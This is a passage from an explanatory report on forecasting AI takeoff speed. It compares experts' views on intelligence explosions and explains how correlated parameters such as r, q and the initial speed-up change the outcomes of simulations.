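In this report's terms, the first row is about whether r stays above 1 over a long stretch. In Martin and Eth's model, it does if improvements don't get much harder to find, no ceiling lies just above human level, and progress is limited by the quality of thinking rather than by slow physical processes. The last condition covers much of the role that cycle time and experiments play in newer models. An explosion driven by better chips also counts, even if no single AI gets smarter.

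Their second row has no exact counterpart among the parameters. A very large initial speed-up would come close, as would enough chips to run huge numbers of the first human-level AIs at once. A project that makes such a jump will probably have no close rival for a while, which is largely why Yudkowsky's column ends with a single project. Martin and Eth don't treat speed alone as enough to produce a single leading project, because several projects could accelerate together.

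Hanson expects a new period of steady exponential growth, like the ones that followed farming and industry but much faster. With output doubling every month, takeoff would be steep even without an explosion of self-sustaining acceleration. Of the columns, only the sceptic's describes a takeoff that most people would experience as gradual.

Some of these views have changed. In November 2026, Christiano told Patel there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. That estimate is about AI itself, but his 2018 test for takeoff speed uses world output. Takeoff could still be slow by that test if building machines took long enough.

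Sceptics and those who expect an intelligence explosion can now be fairly close on whether one starts and still differ greatly on how far it goes. The economist Ege Erdil, for example, is a sceptic, but in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) he gives a chance of about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that the difference isn't huge and that either figure justifies serious preparation, though Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to Forethought, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last for more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several powers of ten.

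### When parameters move together

A simulation that draws each parameter separately can produce contradictory combinations. In Davidson's 2023 model, for example, human-level AI could need only 1,000 times more effective compute than the largest training run so far, even though the remaining distance was set at 10,000-fold. Ruling out such combinations lowered the median distance from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and shortened takeoff from five years to four.

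Takeoff is also faster if human-level AI is easy to build, because developers will get close to it while using only a small share of the world's chips and can then cover most of the remaining distance by buying more. In Davidson's model, AI that comes soon therefore tends to come with a fast takeoff. There is also an argument that takeoff would be faster if AI comes late, because there would be many more chips to run it on.

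Davidson and Houlden draw r and q separately, rather than drawing q and β and calculating r as q divided by β, because the best evidence is about r. That evidence comes from comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software. If someone learned that extra labour helped more than expected, they should keep r where it was and conclude that ideas also get harder to find faster than expected. This is a good argument for drawing those two parameters separately.

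It doesn't cover the initial speed-up, which also depends on q. In the simulation's own equation, 900 times as much labour speeds up progress 2.8-fold if q is 0.15 and 59-fold if q is 0.6. Drawing the initial speed-up and q separately allows a 32-fold speed-up to be paired with a q at which extra labour barely helps. Linking them would make extreme outcomes more likely. A high q gives a fast start, which leads to strong acceleration if r is above 1 but fades quickly if r is below 1.

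A simple example shows how much this kind of error matters. Suppose a very steep takeoff needs a large initial speed-up, a high r and a distant ceiling, each with a probability of 50%. The chance of getting all three is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they always occur together. A shortage of computing for experiments could link them, because it would reduce the initial speed-up, lower r and put some later improvements out of reach.

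Other links make a steep takeoff less likely. Forethought notes that if fully automated research is 30 times as fast as human research, earlier systems may have made research 10 times as fast. Those systems would have made many of the easier discoveries, leaving a lower r and a closer ceiling when the simulation begins. Forethought therefore thinks the main version of its simulation overestimates the size of the explosion.

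Halting forces also depend on the other parameters. A high r makes progress more alarming, which gives governments more reason to step in but less time to do it. A model that samples the rate of stops independently of r will therefore overestimate how many of the steepest takeoffs finish if institutions can react within weeks, and underestimate that number if they need a year or more.
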